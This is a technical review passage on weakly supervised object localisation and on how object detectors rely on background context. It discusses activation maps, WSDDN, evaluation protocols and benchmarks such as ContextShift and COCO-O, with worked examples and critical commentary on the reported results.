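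They then used the five guesses differently, submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. The error fell to 37.1%, even though the guesses covered fewer classes. This suggests that uncertainty about the object's extent caused a noticeable share of the errors.

### Choosing among candidate regions

A class activation map produces one box for each class, so it cannot box each duck separately when an image contains several. Weakly supervised detectors instead score many candidate regions, typically using multiple-instance learning, which treats an image as a bag of regions. If the image has the label "duck", at least one region should contain a duck, and otherwise none should.

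Bilen and Vedaldi (2015), in *Weakly Supervised Deep Detection Networks*, introduced a widely used design, WSDDN. A separate method first proposes candidate regions from edges or colours. The network computes features for each region and passes them through two parallel streams. For region $r$ and class $c$, let $a_{rc}$ be the raw output of the classification stream and $b_{rc}$ that of the detection stream. Then

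$$p_{rc}=\frac{e^{a_{rc}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{rk}}},\qquad d_{rc}=\frac{e^{b_{rc}}}{\sum_q e^{b_{qc}}},\qquad y_c=\sum_r p_{rc}\,d_{rc}$$

The two softmax operations differ only in that $p$ is normalized over the classes within one region, and $d$ over the regions for one class. There is no background class, so even a patch of sky has class probabilities that add up to 1, and only a low $d$ can mark it as unimportant.

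The detector treats the sum $y_c$, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the image contains class $c$. The loss is $-\log y_c$ if the class is present and $-\log(1-y_c)$ if it is absent. At test time, the detector ranks the regions by the product $p_{rc}d_{rc}$ and removes overlapping duplicates.

On Pascal VOC 2007, single WSDDN models reached an mAP50 of about 35, and an ensemble of three reached 39.3. A simpler one-stream network reached 21.6, and the best earlier method reached 31.6.

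According to Zhang and colleagues, most weakly supervised detectors first produce rough boxes (initialisation) and then train further classifiers on them (refinement). A common form of refinement treats the highest-scoring region and those that overlap it well as positive examples, treats most others as background, and repeats the process. Jiang, Ngo and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Region Selection for Weakly Supervised Object Detection*, adjusted this selection by gradually removing easy background from the positives and choosing negatives that were hard for the detector to distinguish from the class.

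Refinement can enlarge a box that is too small, but only slowly. If a positive region must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the selected box, a region that contains that box can have at most twice its area. A later round would also have to score the larger region higher, and training on image labels does not directly reward that.

### Why boxes shrink or spread

In a WSDDN, the weights $d_{rc}$ for a class add up to 1, so $y_c$ is a weighted average of the regions' class probabilities. On an image that contains the class, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the region with the highest probability. The gradient pushes in that direction:

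$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial b_{rc}}=d_{rc}\,(p_{rc}-y_c)$$

A region gains weight if its class probability is above the current weighted average, $y_c$, and loses weight if it is below. Suppose a photograph has one region around a whole person, with a probability of 0.80, and one around the face, with 0.95. With equal weights, $y_c$ is 0.875 and the loss is 0.13. Moving all the weight to the face lowers the loss to 0.05, so the network learns to draw the box around the face.

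The same incentive can extend a box beyond the object. If the network gives a region with a train and its rails a probability of 0.97, and a region with only the train 0.95, the larger region gains weight. Images without trains could counteract this, because the loss penalises any region in them that the network scores highly as a train, but the network learns to discount rails only if some of those images show rails.

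For a class activation map, both failures follow from the fact that $S_c$ is a plain sum over cells. Shuffling the cells of the final grid would not change the score, so the loss cannot distinguish a cell on the duck from one on the water. With a softmax classifier, the gradient for every cell is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_c(x,y)}=P_c-1$$

where $P_c$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. If the head alone raises $P_c$ to 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01 and there is little pressure to respond to the tail as well. As long as there is a gradient, it rewards a response to water as much as a response to feathers.

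Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging over the grid helps because every distinctive part of the object then raises the score, whereas a network that takes the maximum can score highly from one part alone. In their experiments, averaging had a slightly lower localisation error on the validation images, at 43.0% compared with 45.3% for the maximum.

Bilen and Vedaldi's ensemble classified images of people well but located the people poorly, with a classification AP of 94.7 for "person" and a detection AP of 10.8. They report that by far the most important type of failure was drawing a box around only a part, such as a face, and suggest that faces vary less and are more distinctive than the rest of the body.

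A better classifier can be a worse detector. In the basic version of WSDDN, the largest of the three networks was the best at classifying images, but its detection mAP was 25.5, compared with 31.5 for the smallest. Bilen and Vedaldi explain that the largest network was better at recognising objects from their parts. They added a penalty for differences in features between the highest-scoring region and regions that overlapped it by at least 60%. This raised the largest network's mAP by about 4 points but the smallest's by only 1.

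Boxes that include background may be more common than such scores suggest, because a box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the correct box reaches 0.5. A train box made 50% larger by a strip of track still has an IoU of 0.67, so it passes. A box around a face that takes up an eighth of the person's box has an IoU of 0.125, so it counts as a miss. WSDDN's AP for trains, 56.9, was well above its average, but its train boxes may still have included rails.

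*Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Zhu, She and colleagues, 2021) shows an image in which the activation map for "woodpecker" is stronger on the tree trunk than on the bird's tail, so a threshold low enough to include the tail also includes the trunk. *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with fish and water.

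In *ContextLocNet*, Kantorov, Oquab and colleagues (2016) tried to correct the extent of the box by comparing each region with a surrounding frame whose outer sides are 1.8 times as long as the region's. In their contrastive model, the detection score is the region's class score minus the frame's. A box around a face scores low because the frame still contains much of the person, while a box around the whole person scores high. They report that this stops boxes from shrinking to small parts of the object.

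The contrastive model could make localization worse when the background predicts the class. The frame around a tight train box contains rails, and if the network treats rails as evidence of a train, their score counts against the box. Widening the box to include the rails removes the penalty. Kantorov and colleagues also built an additive model, which sums the scores of the box and the frame, and found that it prevented boxes from growing beyond the object.

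### What image labels cannot separate

Suppose trains and rails always appear together in the training images. If one person labels the images for trains and another labels them for rails, their labels will be identical. Any training method will then produce the same boxes from both sets of labels, and those boxes can't be right for both trains and rails. A better architecture or more images of the same kind won't help. The method can succeed only by adding an assumption, such as that objects are compact or stand out from the background.

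The companion doesn't have to be constant to cause trouble. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, divide images into patches and call the content of each patch a cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, or water. They assume that the model has learned the exact probability that an image has the label, given a cue. Even then, a threshold on this probability recovers the object only if

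$$p(\text{label}\mid\text{object cue})\ \ge\ p(\text{label}\mid\text{background cue})$$

for essentially every pair of object and background cues.

Suppose water appears in 80 duck images and 20 others, and webbed feet are visible in 30 duck images and 30 images of geese and gulls. The probability of "duck" is then 80% given water and 50% given feet, so any threshold that includes the feet also includes the water. Adding 200 photographs of water without ducks lowers the probability given water to 80/300, or 27%, and a threshold between 27% and 50% then includes the feet but excludes the water.

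The earlier grid has the same problem if each water cell's value rises from 1 to 4. A threshold below 4 includes the water, and a higher one cuts off the back half of the duck, so the best possible IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Background images can therefore supply the missing information. Choe and colleagues recommend them, along with more images of rarely visible parts of the object. They suspect that a lack of such images makes CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, especially difficult. Every CUB photograph contains a bird, so a classifier only has to learn to tell the species apart, which it can do from small markings. In 66% of cases with randomly chosen settings, the weakly supervised methods did worse on CUB than a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

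Annotators could also click on the train in a handful of images, which is enough to distinguish it from the rails. Since the confusion is the same in every image, those clicks could correct the whole class. However, they would not show how far the object extends. A click on the locomotive is compatible with a box around the locomotive or the whole train, so determining the extent requires at least a few boxes or masks.

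Segment Anything and similar foundation models, trained on very large and varied datasets, can outline the train and the rails separately, but the outlines have no class names. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 review, describes a common way to name them: give each outlined region the class of the weak pseudo-label that overlaps it most. The review warns that this step is sensitive to noise and can amplify errors. For example, if the activation map for "train" covers the rails, the method could outline the rails very precisely and label them "train".

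### Classifiers that learn the companion

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much classifiers depend on objects usually appearing together. It used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels background materials such as grass and water. In the COCO-Stuff training images, skis appear with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times.

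To find the most affected classes, they compared a classifier's average predicted probability for skis in images with and without a person, and did the same for other pairs. A high ratio means that the prediction depends strongly on the companion. They took the 20 most affected pairs and tested each class both with and without its companion. The table gives mAP for a standard classifier and four of the remedies they tried:

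| Training method | With companion | Without companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.2 | 24.5 |
| Remove images that show both | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Weight images without the companion more heavily | 60.8 | 30.4 |
| Penalise overlap between activation maps | 64.9 | 26.4 |
| Split the features | 66.0 | 28.8 |

The gap between 66.2 and 24.5 probably overstates the effect of context. Both tests appear to use the same negative images, but the test without companions has far fewer positives, which lowers precision. For example, a classifier might find 80% of the skis in either test and wrongly report skis in 100 other images. With 1,000 ski images, its precision would be 800/900, or 89%. With 20, it would be 16/116, or 14%, even though it recognises skis equally well in both tests.

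This does not affect comparisons within the right-hand column, where accuracy without the companion can rise by 4.3 points with almost no loss elsewhere. Singh and colleagues achieved this by splitting the network's final features into two halves. When skis appear without a person in training, the network replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights for the first half. The first half therefore has to carry enough information to recognise skis on its own, while both halves remain available when a person is present. For skis, AP without a person rose by 24.2 points.

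They also tested the classifiers on UnRel, a set of photographs of unusual combinations such as a dog riding a bike. Without further training, the standard classifier scored 42.0 mAP, the one with the overlap penalty scored 45.3 and the one with split features scored 52.1. Only three of the 20 classes occur in UnRel, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

For localisation, activation maps matter more than class scores. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the standard classifier's map for "skateboard" is strongest on the person. A box drawn from that map would enclose the person, even though the image label is correct and the classifier's prediction may be too.

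The overlap penalty reduces this problem by discouraging the maps for "skateboard" and "person" from covering the same cells. By itself, the penalty could push both maps onto irrelevant background, so a second term keeps them close to the maps of an ordinary classifier trained beforehand. That classifier has the same bias, which may be why this method helped less than splitting the features.

### Did later methods beat the activation map?

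Between 2016 and 2019, researchers published many methods meant to make activation maps cover more of the object. These methods commonly hid or replaced parts of the image or its features during training, so that the classifier had to use other regions too. Some picked these parts at random, while others picked the highest-scoring ones. Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

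Choe and colleagues found that almost all of this progress disappeared when they compared methods under equal conditions. They tested the original activation map and five later methods on three network architectures and three datasets. For each method, they tried 30 random settings and used the same small set of annotated images to choose among them. They also scored each method at its own best threshold.

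They added two baselines. One trained a simple model directly on the annotated images that the other methods used only for tuning, with 10 images per class for ImageNet and 5 for CUB and OpenImages. The other was the fixed central blob. Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the training images, was the best of the later methods overall. For ImageNet and CUB, the figures are the percentage of images with an IoU of at least 0.5, and for OpenImages they are average precision over pixels:

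| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| Training on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Central blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

Averaged over the datasets, Hide-and-Seek scored 64.0 and the plain activation map 63.8. Choe and colleagues attribute much of the earlier apparent progress to the threshold used to turn a map into a box. Many papers fixed it at 20% of the map's maximum, and the newer methods produced flatter maps, which give larger boxes at a fixed threshold. When each method used its best threshold, the boxes were about equally good. Some papers had also tuned their methods on the test images.

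The small annotated set was more useful for training than for tuning. Training on one or two annotated images per class was enough to beat the activation map on CUB and OpenImages, but ImageNet needed eight to ten. The CUB result is unusually favourable because one image for each of 200 species gives 200 examples of birds, and the model only has to separate bird from background.

Even this comparison gave the weakly supervised methods help they would not have in practice, because choosing the best threshold requires true boxes for the test images. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) instead picked the model with the best classification accuracy and set the threshold automatically from each map. Localisation accuracy fell considerably.

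Part of the problem is deciding when to stop training. Murtaza and colleagues found that localisation often peaks early and then declines while classification continues to improve. This is consistent with the classifier gradually relying more on the most distinctive parts of the object. But Choe and colleagues caution that localisation scores fluctuate a lot early in training, so an early peak may be noise.

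Murtaza and colleagues validate on pseudo-boxes instead of human-drawn boxes. The pseudo-boxes come from methods such as Selective Search, which groups similar neighbouring pixels, or from CLIP. They are inaccurate, but models and thresholds chosen with them came close to those chosen with human boxes. One source of pseudo-boxes is a region proposal network trained on human boxes, so that version still depends on location labels.

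### Weak localisation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work relies less on changing the classifier and more on adding outside knowledge from foundation models. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images, probably including many of empty tracks and of trains in unusual places, so it can help separate objects that always appear together in a small dataset. But Murtaza and colleagues note that CLIP also highlights the most distinctive region for a class name, so it does not automatically solve the problem of locating only part of an object.

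*Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still found a substantial gap between fully supervised methods and those that combine image labels with CLIP or Segment Anything, though it compared masks, which are harder to get right than boxes. Surroundings that often appear with an object also remain a problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) tested a dataset where this is common. A plain vision transformer did much worse on it than an older convolutional network, so a newer architecture isn't necessarily safer. Using one type of network to guide the other reduced the bias.

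Foundation models reliably help when the task is only to divide a scene into objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds that they do this better than specialised methods, and that classifying each segment separately reduces errors from misleading backgrounds. Someone still has to define what counts as one object, since a wheel, a car, and a car with its trailer can all have clean outlines.

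### From weak boxes to a full detector

A weak model's boxes can serve as pseudo-boxes for training an ordinary detector. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a direct way to turn localisation into detection. The detector learns from the pseudo-boxes exactly as it would from boxes drawn by people.

Bilen and Vedaldi checked how often WSDDN's most confident box for a class had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object, using the training images that contained that class. On average, 58.0% of the boxes did. The rate was 86.1% for motorbikes but only 27.5% for people, so a detector trained on these boxes would get a wrong box in nearly three-quarters of the images of people.

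These errors are mostly consistent, which makes them easy to learn. A detector might average out some of the error if the pseudo-boxes were off in random directions, but if they nearly always enclose only the face, it learns that "person" means a face. A region around the whole body might have an IoU of 0.125 with the face box. Fast R-CNN treats regions with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as background, so training would teach the detector to reject boxes around whole people.

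Wang's grape detector likewise drew smaller mosaic virus boxes after retraining on cropped ones. Those boxes came from a fixed rule rather than a weak model, but a detector cannot distinguish the two sources. It should therefore also learn the typical extent of a weak model's boxes, if that extent is consistent.

Pseudo-boxes can also improve a detector, as they did for YOLOE-26, but those boxes came from an existing detector and only filled gaps between other annotations. Filling gaps is much easier than defining a class from image labels, so the gain is little evidence that boxes from activation maps would help.

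Several recent pipelines replace the weak classifier with foundation models. In *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026), a language model that accepts images lists the objects in a scene, Segment Anything outlines every segment it can find, and CLIP matches segments to names. The pipeline then trains YOLO-World on the resulting boxes. Segment Anything produces many unwanted segments, so the filtering step largely determines what gets annotated. If CLIP scores a dog's head higher than the whole dog, this step could again select the part instead of the whole object.

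Even a box drawn by a person doesn't guarantee a correct mask. *Boxes2Pixels* (2026) prompts Segment Anything with boxes that people drew around industrial defects, then trains a second model on the resulting masks. The masks often include shadows and stains, and they sometimes miss thin cracks inside the box. Because these mistakes are systematic, the second model needs a training loss designed to keep it from copying them.

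*Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) instead corrects the model that draws the boxes. It first fine-tunes SAM 3, a recent version of Segment Anything, on the available human annotations, then runs it once over a much larger set of unlabelled images. SAM 3's accuracy varied widely between types of image before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved it most where it had been low. The human boxes probably teach the model the dataset's rules for drawing boxes as well as what the objects look like, but the overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how much came from each.

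The same pipeline marks low-confidence detections as uncertain instead of treating them as background. This should reduce the penalty for finding objects that the first model missed, but it does not correct confident boxes with the wrong extent. To find those, one could compare the pseudo-boxes with a few hundred human boxes for each class. If the median pseudo-box for people has an eighth of the area of the median human box, the weak model has probably found faces. Extra background is harder to spot by size, so for trains a better test is to run the finished detector on photographs of empty track.

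## What detectors use outside the box

Running a detector on photographs of empty track tests whether it reports a train from the usual surroundings alone. The opposite test keeps the object and replaces its surroundings. A detector that used only the pixels inside the box would find the object equally often against any background. Detectors trained on ordinary human-drawn boxes fail this test because the receptive field behind each prediction includes much of the image around the object.

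### The same object on a new background

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer models (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). They took 1,079 COCO photographs, each with a single annotated object, cut each object out along its outline and pasted it onto 30 new backgrounds. The backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene, and contained no objects that a detector could find.

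For each object, the backgrounds ranged from very unlikely to very typical. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked them by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often an object class $o$ and a scene type $p$ appear together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2 P(o,p)-\log_2\bigl(P(o)P(p)\bigr)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

$P(o)$ is the share of images that contain the object, $P(p)$ the share that show the scene, and $P(o,p)$ the share that do both. Suppose that 64 of 1,024 photographs show a harbour, 64 contain a boat, and 32 show a harbour with a boat. Then $P(o)$ and $P(p)$ are both 1/16, $P(o,p)$ is 1/32, and

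$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{-5-(-8)}{5}=0.6$$

If boats were no more common in harbours than elsewhere, only 4 photographs would have both, and the score would be 0. If only one photograph had both, the score would be −0.2. The maximum is 1, for an object and a scene that always occur together.

Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares by running YOLO-World on about 1.8 million Places365 images. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. The score reflects only how often an object and a scene occur together, so a pasted object can score high and still look out of place.

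The table shows the average change from the original photographs:

| Detector | AP50 | Missed objects | False positives | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | −19% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | −13% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | −11% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | −22% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | −7% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

On the altered photographs, the detectors mostly missed objects rather than misclassifying them. AP50 fell much less than the number of misses rose, probably because the detectors missed few objects to begin with. A detector that misses 5 of 100 objects in the original photographs and 16 in the altered ones has 220% more misses, but it still finds 84 objects.

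The fall in predictions overstates how many objects the detectors stopped detecting. An ordinary COCO background may contain clutter that triggers false positives, or real objects that the annotators missed. The new backgrounds had passed a filter that removed images with detectable objects, so some predictions would have disappeared even if the detectors had found every pasted object.

The size of the effect also depends on how the backgrounds are chosen and averaged. The figures above weight all parts of the NPMI scale equally, however rare those pairings of object and background are in real photographs. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked the backgrounds by raw co-occurrence in COCO captions and averaged over those groups, the change in missed objects ranged from −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original images. With a control score based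 only on the spelling of the object and scene names, misses rose by 40% to 126%.

Pasting can leave visible traces that might confuse a detector regardless of the scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five blending methods, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing, and the relation between NPMI and accuracy kept the same general shape. When they replaced everything except the annotated objects with a solid colour, misses rose by 13% on average, less than in the pasting test, and YOLO26 missed slightly fewer objects than before. This suggests that a mismatched scene can harm detection more than a blank background, though the solid-colour test kept the neighbouring objects and used a different set of photographs.

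They also moved, resized or rotated one object within its own photograph and filled the hole it left. Moving the object lowered AP50 by about 6% on average. Rotating it lowered AP50 by 43%, and shrinking it by 19%, but neither change tests context alone, because a rotated dog looks unlike the dogs in the training images even against the right background, and a shrunken one has fewer pixels.

### Missing boxes and low scores

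A detector can miss an object because it draws no suitable box or because it gives the box too low a score. To tell these apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how many objects still had at least one candidate, a predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01. The usual threshold in their tests was 0.25. They then compared the scores of objects that had a candidate both before and after the change of background:

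| Compatibility of the new background | Objects with a candidate | Score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth (NPMI below −0.19) | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth (NPMI above 0.04) | −9.9% | −0.6% |

They conclude that an unfamiliar background mainly stops candidates from forming, so lowering the confidence threshold can't recover most of the lost objects. This is consistent with their threshold tests, in which a large part of the lost recall remained missing even at thresholds near zero.

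The contrast between 22.5% and 3.3% is less informative about the mechanism. An object whose best box drops in score from 0.6 to 0.005 counts as having no candidate, so the score comparison excludes it. The second column therefore covers only objects that still had a candidate after the change. A one-stage detector always outputs a box for every cell, so a missing candidate there means that the nearby boxes were badly placed or had scores close to zero. Recording the raw score of the best-placed box, however low, would distinguish these two causes.

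### Typical surroundings are not always best

In the table above, detectors did best in scenes with middle NPMI values, where the object and scene occur together about as often as chance would predict. If typical surroundings simply helped, detectors should have done best in the scenes with the highest NPMI.

The same pattern appeared in photographs that Zlotnikov and colleagues had not altered, so pasting can't be the whole explanation. They used a scene classifier to label the COCO validation photographs, scored each of 36,335 objects for compatibility with its scene using NPMI, and divided the objects by score into five equal groups. All five detectors had their highest AP50 in the middle group. AP50 was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible group and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible one.

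Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for how objects appear in familiar scenes. For a boat in a harbour, the pattern might include its usual size, position and lighting, and a detector does worse when only some of these match. In a neutral scene, the detector has no such pattern to match and relies more on the object itself.

The peak in the unaltered photographs may have a simpler explanation, because the five groups contain different objects. People appear in almost every type of scene, so their compatibility scores are probably close to zero, and detectors have seen a great many of them in training. The most compatible group may have more books on library shelves and more chairs in conference rooms, and these objects are often small, crowded and partly hidden. Comparing objects of the same class and similar size across the groups would show how much of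 the peak remains.

The pasted objects avoid this problem, since each one appeared on backgrounds across the whole range. But a misplaced object is also more noticeable in a typical scene. A car pasted halfway up a wall in a car park conflicts with what the detector has learned about car parks, whereas the detector has learned less about where a car belongs in a meadow. When Zlotnikov and colleagues used raw co-occurrence in captions instead of NPMI, AP50 rose at first and then levelled off without falling.

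Very unlikely surroundings clearly reduce detection. It is less certain whether very typical surroundings are worse than neutral ones, but none of these tests supports the idea that accuracy keeps rising as the scene becomes more typical.

### Roads, fog and other shifts

Domain adaptation means adjusting a model trained on one kind of image, such as clear streets, to work on another, such as foggy streets. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, studied how the background affects this adaptation, mainly in driving scenes. In one simulated street image, a YOLOv8 detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

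Researchers trained a detector on Cityscapes and set its internal features to zero wherever the image showed road or sky. Removing the road changed the predicted vehicle boxes much more than removing the sky did, especially for small vehicles. This is consistent with the detector having learned to associate vehicles with roads. However, roads border the vehicles, and features near a boundary mix information from both sides, so erasing the road features may also remove some information about the vehicle itself.

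To compare datasets, Son and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy after such a change by the distance between the features of objects with and without the associated background. They call this ratio the domain association gradient. A high value means a small difference in features goes with a large loss of accuracy. They conclude that learned links between objects and backgrounds make detectors generalise poorly to new domains.

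That conclusion is plausible, but the changes between their datasets affect more than the background. Fog also blurs the cars. A detector trained on Cityscapes reached an mAP of 53.7 on Cityscapes and 41.1 on images from the driving simulator CARLA, but the two datasets also differ in their cars, cameras and annotation methods. The masking tests isolate the effect of the background better than the comparison between datasets.

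Training choices can strengthen or weaken a detector's associations with the background. Son and colleagues hid random patches of the training images, which weakened the measured associations and raised mAP from 63.2 to 64.2 on clear Cityscapes photographs and from 51.2 to 53.6 on foggy ones. Another version of the detector, trained without hidden patches, scored highest in clear weather (65.5) but lowest in fog (46.3), so choosing by in-distribution score alone would have selected the worst detector for fog.

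ALDI++, an adaptation method introduced in *Align and Distill* (Kay et al., 2025), gave the opposite result. Son and colleagues found stronger links to the background in the adapted detector than in the ordinary one, although ALDI++ had improved on the best earlier method by 3.5 points of AP50 when moving from clear to foggy Cityscapes. They suggest that when fog obscures the objects, learning from foggy images encourages the detector to rely on the surroundings. An adaptation method can do well on its target dataset and still leave a detector dependent on that dataset's backgrounds.

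### What natural shifts can show

Benchmarks of natural images cover more kinds of change but give less information about the cause. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,782 images of COCO's classes in six forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The AP50-95 of a standard Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 on these images. It was 25.1 in bad weather, which leaves most objects recognisable, but only 9.8 on sketches, which have no colour or texture.

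Most of these shifts change the object as well as its surroundings. A tattooed dog is made of ink lines and has skin behind it instead of a lawn. The difference between the weather and sketch results suggests that the object's appearance matters a great deal. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) describes COCO-DC, a dataset that isolates context better because it changes only the backgrounds in 1,127 COCO images.

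A detector that does better on COCO usually does better on COCO-O too. To correct for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and measured how far each detector lies above or below it:

$$\text{ER}=\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

Effective robustness measures how much better a detector does on COCO-O than its COCO score predicts. The original DETR scored 4.6 points higher than Faster R-CNN on COCO but only 0.7 points higher on COCO-O, so its effective robustness was lower (−1.8 versus −0.4). Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone with a newer transformer raised its effective robustness to 4.3. Changing the parts that combine features and predict boxes made much less difference.

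Effective robustness doesn't measure dependence on context, so detectors that look equally robust on COCO-O can differ considerably in how much they need a familiar background. The five detectors in the ContextShift tests lost almost the same share of their accuracy on COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%. On new backgrounds, in a version of the ContextShift test that included photographs with several objects, their misses rose by between 24% and 72%.

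### Training on altered images

The simplest remedy is to show the detector objects in unfamiliar surroundings during training. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, using one type of alteration each time: replacing the background, or shrinking, enlarging, rotating or moving the object. On 990 unaltered photographs, AP50 rose from 87.7 by between 1.1 and 2.6 points, depending on the alteration, and the number of missed objects fell by between 8.9% and 21.1%.

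These gains may be in recall rather than average precision. The reported AP50 and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1 for every version of the detector. Recall would give this sum if each image counted for one object, whereas average precision would also depend on false positives.

The retrained detectors made 22% to 36% more predictions but found at most 3% more objects, so the newly found objects can't account for most of the increase. The additional boxes might be correct detections of other objects in the photographs, duplicates or false positives, but Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report how many there are of each. A fix for missed objects could make a detector more likely to report objects that are not there, as the grape detector did on unfamiliar crops.

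Even training on new backgrounds improved performance on them only slightly, raising AP50 from 34.6% to 38.5% of the clean score. Training on rotated objects helped far more with rotation, raising the same measure from 59% to 82%. Both background figures are much lower than the 93% that YOLO26 retained in the main experiment, so the two background tests evidently differ in some important way.

Training on new backgrounds raised the average score on the other four alterations from 87.2% to 87.9%, an advantage of only 0.7 points. Zlotnikov and colleagues report that this training generalised best, with an advantage of 11.3 points, but their baseline average also included the difficult background test.

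Training on images with random noise behind the objects worked as well as training on natural scenes, reducing misses on unaltered photographs by 22%. Perhaps any unusual background teaches the detector to rely more on the object. But every augmented version also trained on about 9% more images for the same number of passes through the data, so it received more updates. Adding 11,000 unaltered copies instead would show whether the alterations caused the gain. Repeating the experiment with another detector would also help, since only YOLO26 was retrained.

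### Separating object and background inside the network

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, tried to stop the network from mixing object and background in the first place. A max-pooling layer looks at a small window of the feature map and passes on the largest value, wherever it came from. Mask pooling uses an outline of the objects to average only the object pixels or only the background pixels, whichever are more numerous in the window:

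$$P=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{n_F}\sum_{i\in F}x_i & \text{if } n_F\ge n_B\\[2ex]\dfrac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F$ and $B$ are the sets of object and background pixels in the window, $n_F$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of pixels in each, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. In a 3 × 3 window with five car pixels of value 2 and four road pixels of value 6, max pooling outputs 6, the value of the road pixels, while mask pooling outputs 2, the value of the car pixels.

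They replaced the single max-pooling layer in a ResNet-50 detector, trained it on Cityscapes, and tested it on several datasets. They also pasted the annotated objects onto random photographs. The table gives mAP50:

| Test images | Max pooling | Mask pooling | ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 53.8 | 63.4 | 67.6 |
| KITTI | 44.7 | 59.8 | 48.0 |
| Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds | 43.1 | 59.8 | 50.7 |
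| KITTI objects on random backgrounds | 31.3 | 45.2 | 31.7 |

Random backgrounds lowered the ordinary detector's score on Cityscapes by 34% and the mask-pooling detector's by 19%. But mask pooling needs the true object outlines during both training and use. Those outlines largely reveal the object locations that a detector is supposed to find, so the comparison with the other two columns is not fair.

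The outlines also have to be accurate. When Son and colleagues enlarged or shrank them by about 10%, mAP50 on Cityscapes fell from 73.6 to 65.6 and 64.0, respectively, removing essentially all of the advantage over max pooling. Enlarging them by 20% lowered it to 53.8. A useful control would give the ordinary detector the same outlines as an extra input. If it improved just as much, the benefit would come from the location information rather than from keeping object and background separate.

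### Using the annotated boxes to choose what to alter

Researchers can also use the annotated boxes to choose which parts of a training image to alter. In *InterAug*, Thopalli, S and Thiagarajan (2023) compared three ways of applying random blurs, flips, noise and colour changes. The first altered the whole image, and the second altered only the inside of an object's box. In the third, their own method, they picked a second object, drew the smallest rectangle around both boxes, and altered everything in it, usually except the second object. The second object changes from one training step to the next, so the amount of background altered changes too.

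They fine-tuned three detectors on driving scenes and tested them on new types of scene, new weather and new times of day. For the weather test, for example, they trained on clear and overcast images and tested on fog, rain and snow, among other conditions. The table gives AP50 averaged over the three tests:

| Detector | Whole image | Inside the box | Box with varying context |
|---|---|---|---|
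| Faster R-CNN | 34.3 | 27.4 | 37.5 |
| RetinaNet | 42.8 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
| DETR | 24.9 | 24.1 | 31.0 |

The ranking was the same for every detector and every kind of shift. Thopalli and colleagues suggest that altering only the inside of the box did worst because the amount of background in a box varies with the annotator's judgement. The alterations would then affect different amounts of background for otherwise similar objects, and the detector would learn inconsistent rules. They did not test this by comparing tighter and looser boxes.

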